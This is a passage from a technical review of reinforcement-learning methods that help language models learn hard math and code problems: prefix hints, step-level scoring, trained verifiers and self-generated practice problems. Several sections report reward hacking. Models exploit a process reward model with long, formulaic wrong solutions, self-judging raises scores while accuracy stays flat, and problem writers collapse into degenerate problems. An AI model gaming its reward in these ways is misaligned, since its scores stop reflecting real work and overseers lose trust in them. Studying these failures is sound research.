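Whether practice on one problem family helps with another depends on the skills they require as well as their difficulty. In another Manufactoria experiment, Sun and colleagues replaced the partial-credit warm-up with practice on easier families. After the same basic training, one model practiced matching color patterns, and another practiced reading colors as the digits of a binary number. The first model then mastered the task of finding color sequences, while the second stayed at a low pass rate. The two intermediate families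 were about equally hard, so a difficulty score alone would not have predicted which one would help.

Skills can also transfer unevenly within a single task. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, examined the expressions a model wrote for the Countdown number puzzle. Training carried over to puzzles with more numbers and to expression structures the model had not practiced. But the model mastered long, lopsided expressions later than ones that split the work evenly, and it remained unreliable on some lopsided forms.

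Even when the skills match, training has to reinforce the right steps. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) proved in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* that, in a simplified model, training reinforces a step only if taking it makes final success more likely than not taking it. Suppose the correct first step leads to a right answer 10% of the time, because the model usually botches what follows, while a shortcut works 15% of the time. Training then reinforces the shortcut. If the model were better at the later steps, the correct first step might succeed 50% of the time, and training would reinforce it instead. So a base model that is too weak can learn the wrong method even when its answers are graded correctly.

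The useful range of difficulty also depends on what the model already knows. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) varied the number of hard problems in a model's pretraining data. When pretraining included limited exposure to problems of seven to ten operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 on problems of 15 to 20 operations by more than 22 points. It added less when pretraining had already covered the intermediate problems thoroughly. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026), by contrast, reinforcement learning preserved a model's ability to combine operations but did not extend it. The training problems all had the same depth, and the paper suggests increasing depth gradually.

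Finally, the model has to keep trying different approaches. Suppose it uses trial and error on 80% of its attempts at easy equations and algebra on the other 20%, and both usually work. If trial and error is slightly more reliable, training may reduce the use of algebra to 0.1%. If only algebra works on the next set of problems, their pass rate could fall 200-fold while the model's score on easy ones improves. The composition argument depends on practice strengthening the skills that harder problems need, but a model that settles on fewer approaches can lose those skills.

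*Scaling Up RL* treats this loss of variety as a central obstacle to long training. Raising the sampling temperature only delayed the loss, so the NVIDIA team also kept a small KL penalty and let unlikely words gain probability faster than standard GRPO allows. These measures can help preserve alternatives, but they do not supply problems of intermediate difficulty where those are missing.

Ordinary competition mathematics often seems to lack the conditions for a moving frontier. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran standard RLVR on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested them on two years of the AIME and on MATH500. Average pass@256 fell 0.5 points below that of the base models. The average may hide some newly solved problems, but practice on a large mixed set did not expand the frontier overall.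 When the researchers added a small number of teacher-written solutions to problems near or beyond each model's limit, and chose the training range to match, average pass@256 rose to 9.8 points above that of the base models.

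## The view that hard problems need help: hints, partial credit and feedback

People who hold the third view accept that practice on easy problems can help a model solve harder ones, but doubt that this will help with the hardest ones in any useful amount of time. Consistent with this view, Cai and colleagues' models made more progress once a teacher model had written solutions to a few hard problems. Some proponents generate easier problems for the model to practice on first. Others keep the hard problem and change how the model attempts it or how the training system scores the attempt.

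### What one success costs

The simplest help is more attempts. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and let E be the expected number of attempts until the first success. The model always makes one attempt, and with probability 1 − p it fails and needs E more on average, so E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p. For a 95% chance of at least one success, the model needs about three times as many attempts.

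Beliaev (2026), in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model using about 6 × 10^18 arithmetic operations. With plain GRPO, the model's attempts averaged about 8,000 tokens. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so all of that computation would be enough for about 220,000 attempts, with none left for updating the model.

| Pass rate | Expected attempts for one success | Share of the whole training budget |
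|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 0.05% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 450% |

At a pass rate of 1 in 1,000, the budget covers a first success on about 220 problems. Another success on the same problem costs as much as the first unless the model's pass rate has risen. If the price of computing falls tenfold, the same budget reaches pass rates ten times lower, but that doesn't make up for adding ten steps to a problem, which divides the pass rate by 165 if the model gets each step right 60% of the time. Making more attempts is sensible for a few hundred problems with pass rates around 1 in 1,000, but hopeless at 1 in a million.

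Making the attempts more varied does not solve this problem. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) collected mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning eventually produced a success on about 6% of them. The researchers then tried a bonus for less predictable word choices, a looser limit on how much one update can raise the probability of a rare success, and an objective that rewards pass@k instead of pass@1. None made noticeably more problems solvable, and the first two made the model's output increasingly random.

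They also tested whether adding easier problems would help, by mixing 256 hard problems with 256 that the model solved about 30% of the time. The mixture sped up early progress on the hard problems, but performance on them leveled off below what the model achieved by training on the hard problems alone. They attribute this to "ray interference", in which updates favor problems that already earn rewards and hinder learning on the rest. The result is evidence against the idea that learning easier problems is enough to bring harder ones within reach, at least for an arbitrary mix of competition problems. However, the easier problems were not chosen to teach skills that the hard ones required, and such matching mattered a great deal in Sun and colleagues' experiments.

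### Starting partway through a solution

STaR showed the model the final answer. Several newer methods instead give it a prefix, the opening part of a correct solution, and let it finish. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time almost never solves a 20-step problem, but it succeeds 7.8% of the time when given the first 15 steps.

Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, measured accuracy with increasingly long prefixes of real solutions. Accuracy stayed near zero until the prefix revealed the key idea, then jumped.

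Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *From Data-Centric to Sample-Centric*, give prefixes only to problems that need them. Their system, LPPO, handles a problem as follows:

1. The model makes a group of attempts without help. If any succeeds, training proceeds as usual.
2. If all fail and the system has an expert model's solution, it picks a random fraction between 30% and 80%, takes that much of the solution, and cuts it back to the last complete line.
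3. The problem returns in the next batch with this prefix attached. The model writes the rest several times, the verifier marks the final answers, and GRPO uses the marks.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 9,200 problems, 817 of which had expert solutions. GRPO averaged 44.3% on six mathematics tests. LPPO also gives more weight to problems whose pass rates are rising, and this alone raised the average to 46.8%. Adding prefixes raised it to 48.8%, so the prefixes account for 2.0 of the 4.5 points gained. These general tests don't measure how many of the hinted problems the model later solved without a hint.

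A prefix cut at a random point can easily miss the useful range, because it may be so short that every attempt fails or so long that every attempt succeeds. In *G2RPO-A*, Guo, Deng and colleagues found that simply inserting correct steps gave limited gains, and they too used guidance that adapts during training.

### Holding the pass rate near 50%

Beliaev's method, AdaPrefix-GRPO, supplies the opening part of a solution, called a prefix, and keeps adjusting its length so that about half of all attempts succeed. Before training, the model attempts 512 problems with 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the solution supplied, and the system picks the share at which the model would succeed about half the time. The model then tries each problem four times with that share. Problems that look harder than average get a prefix up to 15 percentage points longer, and easier ones get a shorter prefix. Without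 these offsets, an average success rate of 50% could come from a mix of problems the model always solves and problems it always fails.

Every ten updates, the system pools the marks from about 5,000 attempts and adjusts the base length by drawing a line through its last two measurements. For example, if the model succeeded 58% of the time with 50% of each solution supplied and 54% of the time with 46% supplied, success fell by one point for each point of prefix removed. The line then predicts 50% success with 42% supplied, so the next setting is 42%. The prefixes shrink as the model improves, and over the last fifth of training the system reduces them to zero regardless of the success rate.

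Beliaev trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 6,800 hard problems with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, then tested it without prefixes on 1,000 held-out problems of the same difficulty. Each trained model used the same training compute, not counting the measurements made before training.

| Training | Solved with one attempt | Solved within 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8% | 32.8% |
| GRPO, 8 attempts per problem | 30.1% | 35.1% |
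| GRPO, 16 attempts per problem | 31.7% | not reported |
| Prefix lengths fixed before training | 36.2% | not reported |
| AdaPrefix-GRPO | 48.2% | 56.3% |

On problems for which the model had never seen any part of a solution, GRPO barely changed the share solved within 16 attempts, while adaptive prefixes raised it by more than 20 points (last column). On problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts, the model trained with adaptive prefixes succeeded without help about 17% of the time on the first attempt and 22% within 16.

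Some of these problems may have had pass rates of a few percent from the start. The advantage over GRPO also shrank as model size increased, from 22 points at 0.6 billion parameters to 9 at 4 billion. The result comes from one researcher who has not released the training code, so it needs to be replicated.

Controlling the pass rate exactly probably matters less than avoiding the extremes. Targets of 37.5%, 50% and 62.5% gave scores between 46.5% and 48.2%, a difference within the margin of error, while a target of 12.5% gave 41.9%. Beliaev acknowledges that a model may learn less from completing the last few lines of a solution than from solving the whole problem, even if its pass rate is 50% on both.

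### Prefixes from the model's own successes

If the prefix comes from a stronger model, a supporter of the sharpening view can object that the new ability came from that model. Setlur and colleagues' method, PrefixRL, largely avoids this objection by taking prefixes from the base model's own solutions. The base model was a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had already learned from another model's reasoning. They sampled from it until it solved each hard problem once, then cut prefixes of several lengths from that solution and trained the model on the problem both with and without them.

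PrefixRL still needs about 1/p attempts to find a success, but it does that search only once. Ordinary GRPO uses a success found after 1,000 attempts in one update and then discards it, while PrefixRL reuses it in later updates. Compared with fine-tuning on the same successes and then running reinforcement learning, PrefixRL reached the same training reward with half the compute, including the initial sampling. Its final accuracy on the original training problems was more than three times as high, and its pass@1 on the 2025 AIME was 12 points higher.

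These results fit the sharpening view's account of where solutions come from, because the base model wrote every prefix. They also show how much ordinary RLVR can leave unused. A solution that the base model writes once in several hundred attempts may be too rare for GRPO to reinforce but still usable as a hint.

### When the model comes to rely on the hint

A model that is given the start of someone else's solution could learn to finish such solutions without learning to start one itself. The opening steps are often the hard part, and a long prefix may contain nearly the whole answer.

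At least some of the skill carries over to problems without prefixes. Setlur and colleagues saw accuracy on the original problems rise even when they trained only on versions with prefixes. Beliaev's model scored 44.8% without help when the system never forced the prefixes to zero, compared with 48.2% when it did. The gap understates how much withdrawing the prefixes matters, because they shrank as the model improved even when the system didn't force them to zero.

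Qu and colleagues' explanation is that once a model can finish from a promising intermediate point, it only has to reach that point, or a similar one, by itself. They add that reasoning models often go back over earlier steps, and when they do this after being given a prefix, they also practice the part of the solution it contains.

The researchers tested this by changing one instruction to tell the model not to repeat, paraphrase or refer to anything in the prefix. Their method uses the shortest prefix that lets the base model succeed, and trains on equal numbers of problems with and without prefixes. With the changed instruction, the model solved more problems with prefixes and fewer without them. The score during hinted training can therefore rise while the model loses the ability that the training was meant to build, and only tests without hints can detect this.

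With the normal instruction, the method solved about 10% more of the hard training problems within 16 attempts than standard training did. Half of its training data had no prefix, which also limits how much the model could come to depend on prefixes.

### Partial credit for the steps

Partial credit gives failed attempts different scores without changing the problem. Sun and colleagues did this by counting the tests a program passed. Mathematical solutions have no such tests, so Agrawal and colleagues' method, VeriGate, scores each step of the reasoning with a neural network called a process reward model. It uses these scores only when every attempt in a group fails, and runs ordinary GRPO when the group contains both right and wrong answers.

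Suppose two failed attempts have three steps each. The steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 in the first attempt and 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 in the second. VeriGate adds to each step's score the scores of all later steps in that attempt, which gives 1.9, 1.0 and 0.2 for the first and 1.1, 0.2 and 0.1 for the second. It then subtracts the mean of these six totals, 0.75, and divides by their standard deviation, 0.65. Both opening steps scored 0.9, but the one in the first attempt gets an advantage of +1.77 and the one in the second gets +0.54, because the later steps in the first attempt scored higher.

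With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the average score on six tests rose from 24.8% with GRPO to 27.8%. About 70% of that gain came from one test, AMC. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 42.0% to 43.6%.

A harder trial used only the 2,969 MATH problems on which the smaller model still failed every attempt after one pass of GRPO. After training on these alone, VeriGate's model scored 35.0% on MATH500, compared with 20.0% for GRPO. Much of the 15-point difference may come from VeriGate avoiding damage that GRPO did to the model, because GRPO reached 39.8% when it trained on the whole MATH set. Step scores gave the model something to learn from in this trial, but its success on the hard problems themselves stayed near zero.

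### How a model exploits an imperfect score

A process reward model is a trained network that makes mistakes, and a model trained on its scores will learn to exploit them. Agrawal and colleagues showed this by rewarding each attempt with the product of its step scores. The product rose quickly, but the share of correct answers barely changed. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 14.2% on MATH500, compared with 39.8% for GRPO. Its wrong solutions that earned high rewards tended to be longer, with more steps and more stock phrases.

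A second process reward model, not used in training, gave these solutions an average score of only 0.03, while the one used in training gave them 0.51. VeriGate's solutions averaged 0.14 from the second model and 0.20 from the one used in training. VeriGate's model had therefore adapted less to a particular scorer, although its share of correct answers on the hard problems was no higher.

Restricting the scores to failed groups protects training on problems the model sometimes solves, but not on the hard problems, where the process reward model was least reliable. On the difficult DAPO-MATH set, it gave many correct solutions low scores.

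Agrawal and colleagues also prove that adding the same amount to every total in a group does not change the advantages. But a writing style that adds 0.1 to each step's own score adds more to the totals of early steps than to the totals of late steps, so it can still change the update.

### What a group of failures can teach

Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, try to learn from uniform groups without a second scorer. Their method, RL-ZVP, rewards attempts when all are right and penalizes them when all are wrong. The size of the adjustment depends on the token's entropy H, a measure of how undecided the model was when it chose that token:

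advantage = αH if every attempt is right;

advantage = −α(H_max − H) if every attempt is wrong.

Here H_max is the highest entropy in that attempt, and α is a constant, usually 0.1. When every attempt in a group fails, the tokens the model was surest about get the largest penalty. The tokens it was least sure about get almost no penalty, because they often mark places where the solution could have gone another way.

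A simpler case shows what failures can contribute. Suppose training pushes equally against every wrong attempt. On average, whatever probability the wrong attempts lose goes to the right ones. In the log-odds terms used earlier, the average push works out to

p ∇logit(p).

So a group of failures does contain a signal, but its strength is proportional to the pass rate, p. At a pass rate of 0.001, the signal's weight is 0.001, and the random effects of the particular failures easily outweigh it. At a pass rate of zero, there is no signal. Entropy weights can still change the model, but on a problem it never solves, they depend only on the model's own uncertainty and don't favor the right answer.

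RL-ZVP nevertheless beat GRPO by a reported average of 2.8 points across six tests with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and by 5.2 points with an 8-billion-parameter one. The larger model initially solved fewer than 5% of its training problems. Its accuracy dropped sharply early in training with GRPO but rose steadily with RL-ZVP, so part of the gain may come from better stability.

Tests with parts of the method removed, on the smaller model and three of the benchmarks, suggest that failures alone add little.

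| Groups that contribute to the update | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Mixed groups only (GRPO) | 46.8% |
| Mixed groups and all-wrong groups | 47.3% |
| Mixed groups and all-right groups | 47.8% |
| All groups (RL-ZVP) | 49.9% |

The full gain appears only when both kinds of uniform group contribute, which is hard to explain and may be partly noise. The gain also depends on α. At 0.05 the model did no better than with GRPO, and at 0.3 it did worse. Le and colleagues do not report how many problems went from no successes to some, so the higher test scores don't show that the model learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

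Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, came close to testing the equal push. One of their methods gives every wrong attempt an advantage of −1, even when the whole group fails. On arithmetic puzzles that the base model solved 2.5% of the time, training with this method raised accuracy to about 80%, compared with 74% for GRPO. The method made no difference for models that had already been fine-tuned and started at 30% to 40%.

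The extra six points may come from rare successes rather than from the failed groups, because the same method also learns much more from them than GRPO does. It gives a single success among 16 attempts an advantage of 15, about four times what GRPO gives it.

### Feedback from a trained verifier

A right-or-wrong mark doesn't show where a solution went wrong. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) train a language model as a verifier that reads an attempt, accepts or rejects it, and writes feedback explaining what went wrong. The model that wrote the attempt then revises it, for up to 20 rounds.

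The training relies on mistakes being easier to find with a correct solution at hand. One copy of Qwen3-8B receives both the attempt and a reference solution, and another receives only the attempt. Training makes the second copy's feedback match the first's, and separately rewards the second copy for accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. At test time, the verifier works without reference solutions.

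Wu and Raghunathan tested it on about 150 competition problems that Qwen3-8B had failed in all 32 attempts. With feedback from the trained verifier, the model solved 5.5% of them by the last round, about twice as many as with an untrained verifier. Qwen3-32B, which is four times as large, solved 2.7% without feedback. On science questions chosen the same way, feedback raised the score from 1.5% to 21.0%.

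The model loses these gains without the verifier, so the researchers also used the verifier in training. They started with a version of Qwen3-8B that ordinary RLVR could no longer improve. The model attempted each problem, received feedback and revised. Its reward depended only on whether an answer checker accepted the final answer. The researchers then tested the model's first attempts, before any feedback.

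| Training | First attempt, problems at 0 of 32 | First attempt, problems below 20% | Problems at 0 of 32, after 20 rounds of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR until it stopped improving | 10.7% | 36.7% | not reported |
| Further training with feedback | 14.7% | 47.7% | 27.3% |

The same amount of additional RLVR without feedback did not improve first-attempt accuracy, so practice at correcting mistakes also made the model better at avoiding them. But ordinary RLVR had already reached 10.7% on test problems that the base model failed 32 times, which is some support for the frontier view.

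Most of the gain in first-attempt accuracy didn't need a trained verifier. Averaged over the two sets, first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7% to 31.2% with the trained verifier, and to 29.8% when the model wrote its own feedback and never saw a reference solution. Training with the first half of each solution as a prefix gave 29.1%, but that prefix was fixed, so the result is weak evidence about Beliaev's adaptive prefixes. The trained verifier's advantage was larger when feedback continued at test time. After 20 rounds, accuracy was 43.3% with the trained verifier and 39.4% with self-written feedback.

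A model can exploit a trained verifier just as it can exploit a step scorer. When the untrained Qwen3-8B judged its own revisions, the scores it gave rose from round to round while accuracy stayed flat. Training made the verdicts more reliable but not perfect. During training, though, only the answer checker determines the model's reward, so a favorable verdict from the verifier doesn't increase it.

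### Comparing the remedies

The gains in the table come from different models and tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The last column covers tests without the help used in training, except in the first row and the RL-ZVP row.

| Remedy | Outside information | Extra cost | Pass rates tested | Gain | After the help ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More attempts (Beliaev) | None | 1/p attempts per success | Hard set, 22.8% on average | 1.6 points for 16 attempts over 8, at equal compute | Nothing to remove |
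| LPPO (Chen and colleagues) | Expert solutions to 817 problems | Second group of attempts after a failed one | No success in a group | 2.0 points from prefixes | Gain holds on general tests |
| AdaPrefix-GRPO (Beliaev) | Solutions to all hard problems | Measurements before training | Hard set, including problems at 0 of 16 | 18.1 points | Gain holds; solves 17% of problems that began at 0 of 16 |
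| PrefixRL (Setlur and colleagues) | None beyond the answers | 1/p attempts, once per problem | Almost no success in 512 attempts | Over three times the final training accuracy | Gain holds on original problems |
| VeriGate (Agrawal and colleagues) | A trained step scorer | Scoring every failed group | No success in a group of 8 | 3.0 and 1.6 points | Gain holds on general tests; hardest problems stay near zero |
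| RL-ZVP (Le and colleagues) | None | Tuning α | All right or all wrong | 2.8 and 5.2 points | Nothing to remove |
| Training with a trained verifier (Wu and Raghunathan) | Reference solutions, to train the verifier | Several rounds of feedback per problem | 0 of 32, and below 20% | 4.0 and 11.0 points | These are unaided gains |

The strongest evidence for the third view comes from prefixes, which make success more likely while a reliable verifier still gives the final mark. RL-ZVP and VeriGate replace the missing mark with another signal, and neither has been shown to help a model solve problems it had never solved.

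Most prefix methods need a complete solution, which nobody has for an unsolved problem. PrefixRL can work without one only if the model finds the first success by itself. Self-written feedback needs neither a solution nor an early success, but it does need a way to check the final answer. Wu and Raghunathan report the results of self-written feedback only as an average over problems the base model never solved and problems it solved up to 20% of the time, so it is unclear how much the feedback helps on problems the model never solved.

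## The view that hard problems need help: generated stepping-stone problems

Prefixes and feedback help a model with the hard problem itself. Another remedy is to add stepping-stone problems, which are easier and give practice in what the hard one requires. Huang and colleagues used shorter multiplications this way, but most hard problems come with no such series. The easier problems that Qu and colleagues added were not matched to the hard ones, and they did more harm than good. A person or a model therefore has to write suitable problems.

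### A teacher rewarded for the student's progress

A model that can't solve a hard calculus problem may still be able to write useful exercises on the chain rule. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* with a method called SOAR. They collected competition problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts: 719 from MATH, 1,428 from HARP, and 316 from OlympiadBench. They used half of each set for training and half for testing.

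SOAR uses two copies of the model, a teacher that writes problems and a student that trains on them. One round goes as follows:

1. The teacher writes 256 problems with answers, and the software divides them into four sets of 64. The teacher's prompt lists topics such as algebra and geometry but never includes a hard problem.
2. The student trains on one set for ten reinforcement-learning updates, with the teacher's answers as the answer key. It then attempts 64 of the real hard problems. The software does this four times for each set, always starting from the same student.
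3. Each set earns a reward equal to the average change in the share of hard problems the student solves. Training makes the teacher more likely to write problems like those in the sets that helped most.
4. When the average reward over three rounds exceeds one percentage point, a student trained on the best set becomes the new starting student, and the software saves that set.

Each run saved between 128 and 256 questions. Sundaram and colleagues then trained fresh copies of the model on the hard training problems and the saved questions. The table shows the share of held-out hard problems that each model solved within 32 attempts.

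| Training problems | MATH | HARP | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.5% | 6.4% | 5.8% |
| Hard problems only | 9.6% | 8.2% | 6.9% |
| Hard problems only, four times the attempts | 12.4% | not tested | not tested |
| Hard problems and SOAR's questions | 18.9% | 12.3% | 10.6–12.0% |
| Hard problems and 128 real MATH problems | 21.8% | 11.9% | 14.6% |
| Hard problems and 6,750 real MATH problems | 22.0% | 16.2% | 13.1% |

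SOAR's questions nearly doubled the MATH score compared with training on the hard problems alone. They also helped on OlympiadBench, which wasn't used to train the teacher. Success was still rare, since pass@1 on MATH rose only from 0.5% to 1.7%. Some of these problems had pass rates above zero from the start, despite 128 failures in a row, since the untrained model scored 7.5%.

A SOAR run occupied 32 GPUs for 48 to 60 hours, 16 to 20 times the GPU time of an ordinary training run on the hard problems, so the control with four times the attempts doesn't settle whether SOAR is a good use of computation. Where easier problems already exist, a random 128 of them did better than SOAR on two of the three tests and about as well on the third, so SOAR makes most sense for subjects that lack such a collection.

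Questions from an untrained teacher sometimes worked as well as those from a trained one. Training mainly made the teacher produce good sets of questions more reliably. Sundaram and colleagues describe this as sharpening the teacher's ability to write problems. The trained teacher was no better than the base model at solving the hard problems.

### Good questions with wrong answers

Nobody checked the teacher's answers during training, and most of them were wrong. Sundaram and colleagues later had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge whether each question was complete and solvable and whether its answer was correct. One question gave only the formula f(x) = (x² + 1)/(x − 1), asked for the value of x, and listed the answer as 2.

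They also trained teachers with a more common reward, which depends on the student's pass rate and favors problems that are hard but solvable. The last column estimates the number of distinct ideas in a set of 128 questions.

| Source of questions | Well posed | Correct answer | Distinct ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained teacher | 53.6% | 23.2% | 34.9 |
| Teacher rewarded for pass rate | 63.5% | 55.5% | 10.8 |
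| Teacher rewarded for progress | 70.0% | 36.5% | 32.0–34.7 |
| Questions SOAR saved | 64.6% | 32.8% | 28.3 |

The teachers rewarded for pass rate wrote the most correct answers, but students trained on their questions solved 14.1% of the held-out MATH problems within 32 attempts, compared with 18.9% for students trained on SOAR's questions. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that a question's structure matters more than whether its answer is correct.

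The table supports only part of that conclusion. It shows that a set of questions can help even when two thirds of its answers are wrong. But 64.6% of the saved questions were well posed, compared with 63.5% of those from the teachers rewarded for pass rate, so well-posedness can't explain the difference between them, and variety fits better. Isolating the effect of correct answers would require correcting the wrong ones and training on the same questions again.

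Wrong answers in the key do little harm. If the student never reaches the wrong answer, all its attempts fail and the question has almost no effect. The student also earned a few points for putting any answer in the required box, so a question with a wrong key could still teach it to finish its solutions.

### Taking a hard problem apart

*MagicBeanStalk* starts from the hard problems that SOAR's teacher is never given. The researchers pooled about 78,000 openly available mathematics problems and had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b attempt each one eight times. The model solved only 12.2% of the problems on some attempts but not others. It solved most of the rest every time and failed 6.3% every time. A filter that keeps only problems with mixed results would discard that 6.3%, although those problems require what the model has yet to learn.

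In a preliminary test, the researchers took 98 problems that gpt-oss-120b had failed on every attempt. They got correct solutions from a pool of five stronger models and extracted the reasoning steps each solution needs. For each problem, they produced one easier problem that uses some of the same steps and put it in the prompt with its solution. With this worked example, gpt-oss-120b solved 78 of the 98 problems at least once, and its average accuracy rose from 0% to 46.9%.

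Luck explains little of this, because eight new attempts without help solved only 9.5% of a larger group of failed problems. The model could evidently carry out most of these solutions once it saw the right approach. The example may have helped mainly by pointing to a technique, as a hint does.

For training, the researchers want problems that the model can learn from without an example in the prompt. Stronger models split each hard problem into as many as three easier ones, then split those again, up to three levels deep. The researchers count a split as useful only if seeing the solved parts helps at least one of several test models with the whole problem. The stronger models then write new, harder versions of the smallest parts and combine them into a new problem with the same structure as the original. The researchers keep the new problem if gpt-oss-120b solves it in one to seven of eight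 attempts, at least once within the length limit.

Asking a strong model directly for variants of the hard problem is much easier, but it tends to produce the same problem with different numbers or a different story. The full method produced usable training problems for 74.7% of about 1,250 problems that gpt-oss-120b had failed eight times, compared with 43.8% for direct requests.

After training on the new problems, gpt-oss-120b averaged 69.8% on eight mathematics tests, up from 61.2%. It averaged 62.3% after training on the whole collection, 67.0% after training on the collection's mixed-mark problems, and 66.8% after training on direct variants. DeepSeek v4 Flash, which trained on the same new problems, rose from 72.4% to 77.9%.

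These scores come from tests that cut each answer off at about 16,000 tokens. With twice that limit, gpt-oss-120b scored 75.9% without the training and 77.4% with it, so much of the gain at the shorter limit probably came from reaching answers sooner. There is better evidence that training did more than this on a set of 47 very hard competition problems, where it raised the score from 16.2% to 27.1% even at the longer limit.

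The trained model solved 25.0% of the original 1,250 hard problems at least once in eight attempts, compared with 23.2% for a model trained on direct variants and 9.5% for an untrained model. The elaborate construction therefore had a smaller advantage over direct variants on the problems it started from than on new tests. The experiment is good evidence that matched problems help, but it doesn't show a model improving by itself, because stronger models solved the hard problems, chose the skills and wrote the exercises.

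### An interpreter that supplies the answer

SOAR and *MagicBeanStalk* change the problems but still train the model on marks. *The Frontier Must Grow* (Schröder, 2026) trains on correct answers instead. Qwen3-4B wrote short programs in the language Lua and predicted what each would print, without writing out any reasoning. The Lua interpreter ran each program, and its output was the correct answer.

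The model predicted each program's output four times. If at least one prediction was wrong, the program went into a training pool, paired with the interpreter's output. A program with pass rate p therefore entered the pool with probability 1 − p⁴. This probability is 34% at a pass rate of 0.9, 94% at 0.5 and 100% at zero, so the pool included every program the model always got wrong.

Schröder ran three rounds, which added 300, 600 and 1,200 programs. In each round, the latest model wrote the new programs, and Schröder then fine-tuned the original Qwen3-4B on the whole pool. He repeated the experiment four times and tested the models on 2,340 fresh programs.

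| Model | Programs in training | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no training | 0 | 8.3% |
| After round 1 | 300 | 8.7% |
| After round 2 | 900 | 13.8% |
| After round 3 | 2,100 | 16.7% |
| One fit on programs by the untrained model | 900 | 12.4% |
| One fit on programs by the untrained model | 2,100 | 14.6% |

The score doubled, but most of the gain was possible without the rounds. When the untrained model wrote all 2,100 programs and Schröder trained it on them once, it reached 14.6%. Training in rounds scored 2.1 points higher, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 4.6, so the difference could be due to chance.

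The training improved the model's ability to give a program's output straight away. The same Qwen3-4B already scored at least 47.3% with no extra training when it could reason before answering, so the programs weren't beyond it in any broad sense.

In earlier experiments, Schröder had tried training the model from marks, on an exam of 889 programs that the untrained model had failed. After three rounds, fine-tuning on the model's own verified reasoning solved 21 of them, and two versions of policy gradient solved 4 and 12. Three runs trained on the interpreter's answers solved 67, 83 and 59. The methods differed in other ways too, but one would expect a gap this large if correct answers help with problems the model can't learn from marks.

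### Which loops the limit covers

The log-odds weights used earlier to compare GRPO and related methods show how much the supplied answer matters. Because an attempt here consists only of an answer, fine-tuning on the correct output maximizes log p directly, without needing a sampled success. At a pass rate of 0.001, the weight is 0.999, about 125 times that of a method that averages over the successes in eight sampled attempts.

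The limit therefore applies to every loop where the only training signal for a problem is right-or-wrong marks on the model's own attempts, regardless of who wrote the problem. That includes standard RLVR and success-filtered self-training without hints. It doesn't include training on answers from an interpreter, a person or a stronger model.

The limit applies to each problem separately, so SOAR can work within it by having the student practice on other problems. SOAR's teacher has a similar limit, because it gets no signal if all four problem sets change the student's score equally. The method depends on the model writing a helpful set of problems more often than it solves a hard problem.

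Correct answers get around the limit only where something can supply them. An interpreter can produce the output of any program that finishes, but a proof checker can't write a missing proof, and a test suite can't write the program it tests. STaR's small gain from hints on grade-school word problems suggests that even a correct final answer may not be enough if the steps are the hard part.

In software repair, for example, tests can check a proposed fix to a code repository, but they don't provide one. When Schröder applied the wider version of his loop to such tasks, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on successful work by a 27-billion-parameter one. It then solved an average of 23.0 of 46 tasks, up from 20.0, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.18). Schröder also points to the small amount of training material and to faults in the test setup, so the result doesn't show that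 missing answers prevented a clear gain.

### How problem writers collapse

A loop that writes its own problems needs some way to prefer useful ones. An obvious reward for the problem writer is p(1 − p), which is highest at a pass rate of 50%. Many systems instead pay 1 minus the measured pass rate, and nothing if every attempt fails. With k attempts, the expected reward for a problem is then

1 − p − (1 − p)^k.

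This peaks at a pass rate of 26% with 8 attempts and 11% with 32, so the ideal problem is harder when the model gets more attempts.

Both rewards depend only on the pass rate, so a writer can get the maximum reward by repeating the same kind of problem, or by producing a badly worded one that the model reads correctly half the time. Sundaram and colleagues rewarded three teachers in this way. The teachers' problems lost about two thirds of their variety, and the students of one teacher made little or no progress on the hard problems.

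Longer training makes the collapse easier to see. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) used three copies of a 7-billion-parameter theorem prover on 3,323 theorems in Lean. For each unsolved theorem, one copy writes a related, easier theorem, and another tries to prove both. The third, called the Guide, scores how relevant and clearly stated the new theorem is. The first copy's reward is the Guide's score multiplied by 1 minus the pass rate.

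Without the Guide, the writer increasingly produced long statements of the form "A or B or C". These made up more than 80% of its output late in training, compared with less than 10% of the original theorems. The prover could solve many of them, so it had more material to learn from, but it proved fewer of the original theorems. Bailey and colleagues estimate that the share of theorems proved would eventually level off at 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it. They treat differences below 1.1 points with caution, so the Guide's 1.6-point benefit looks real but small.

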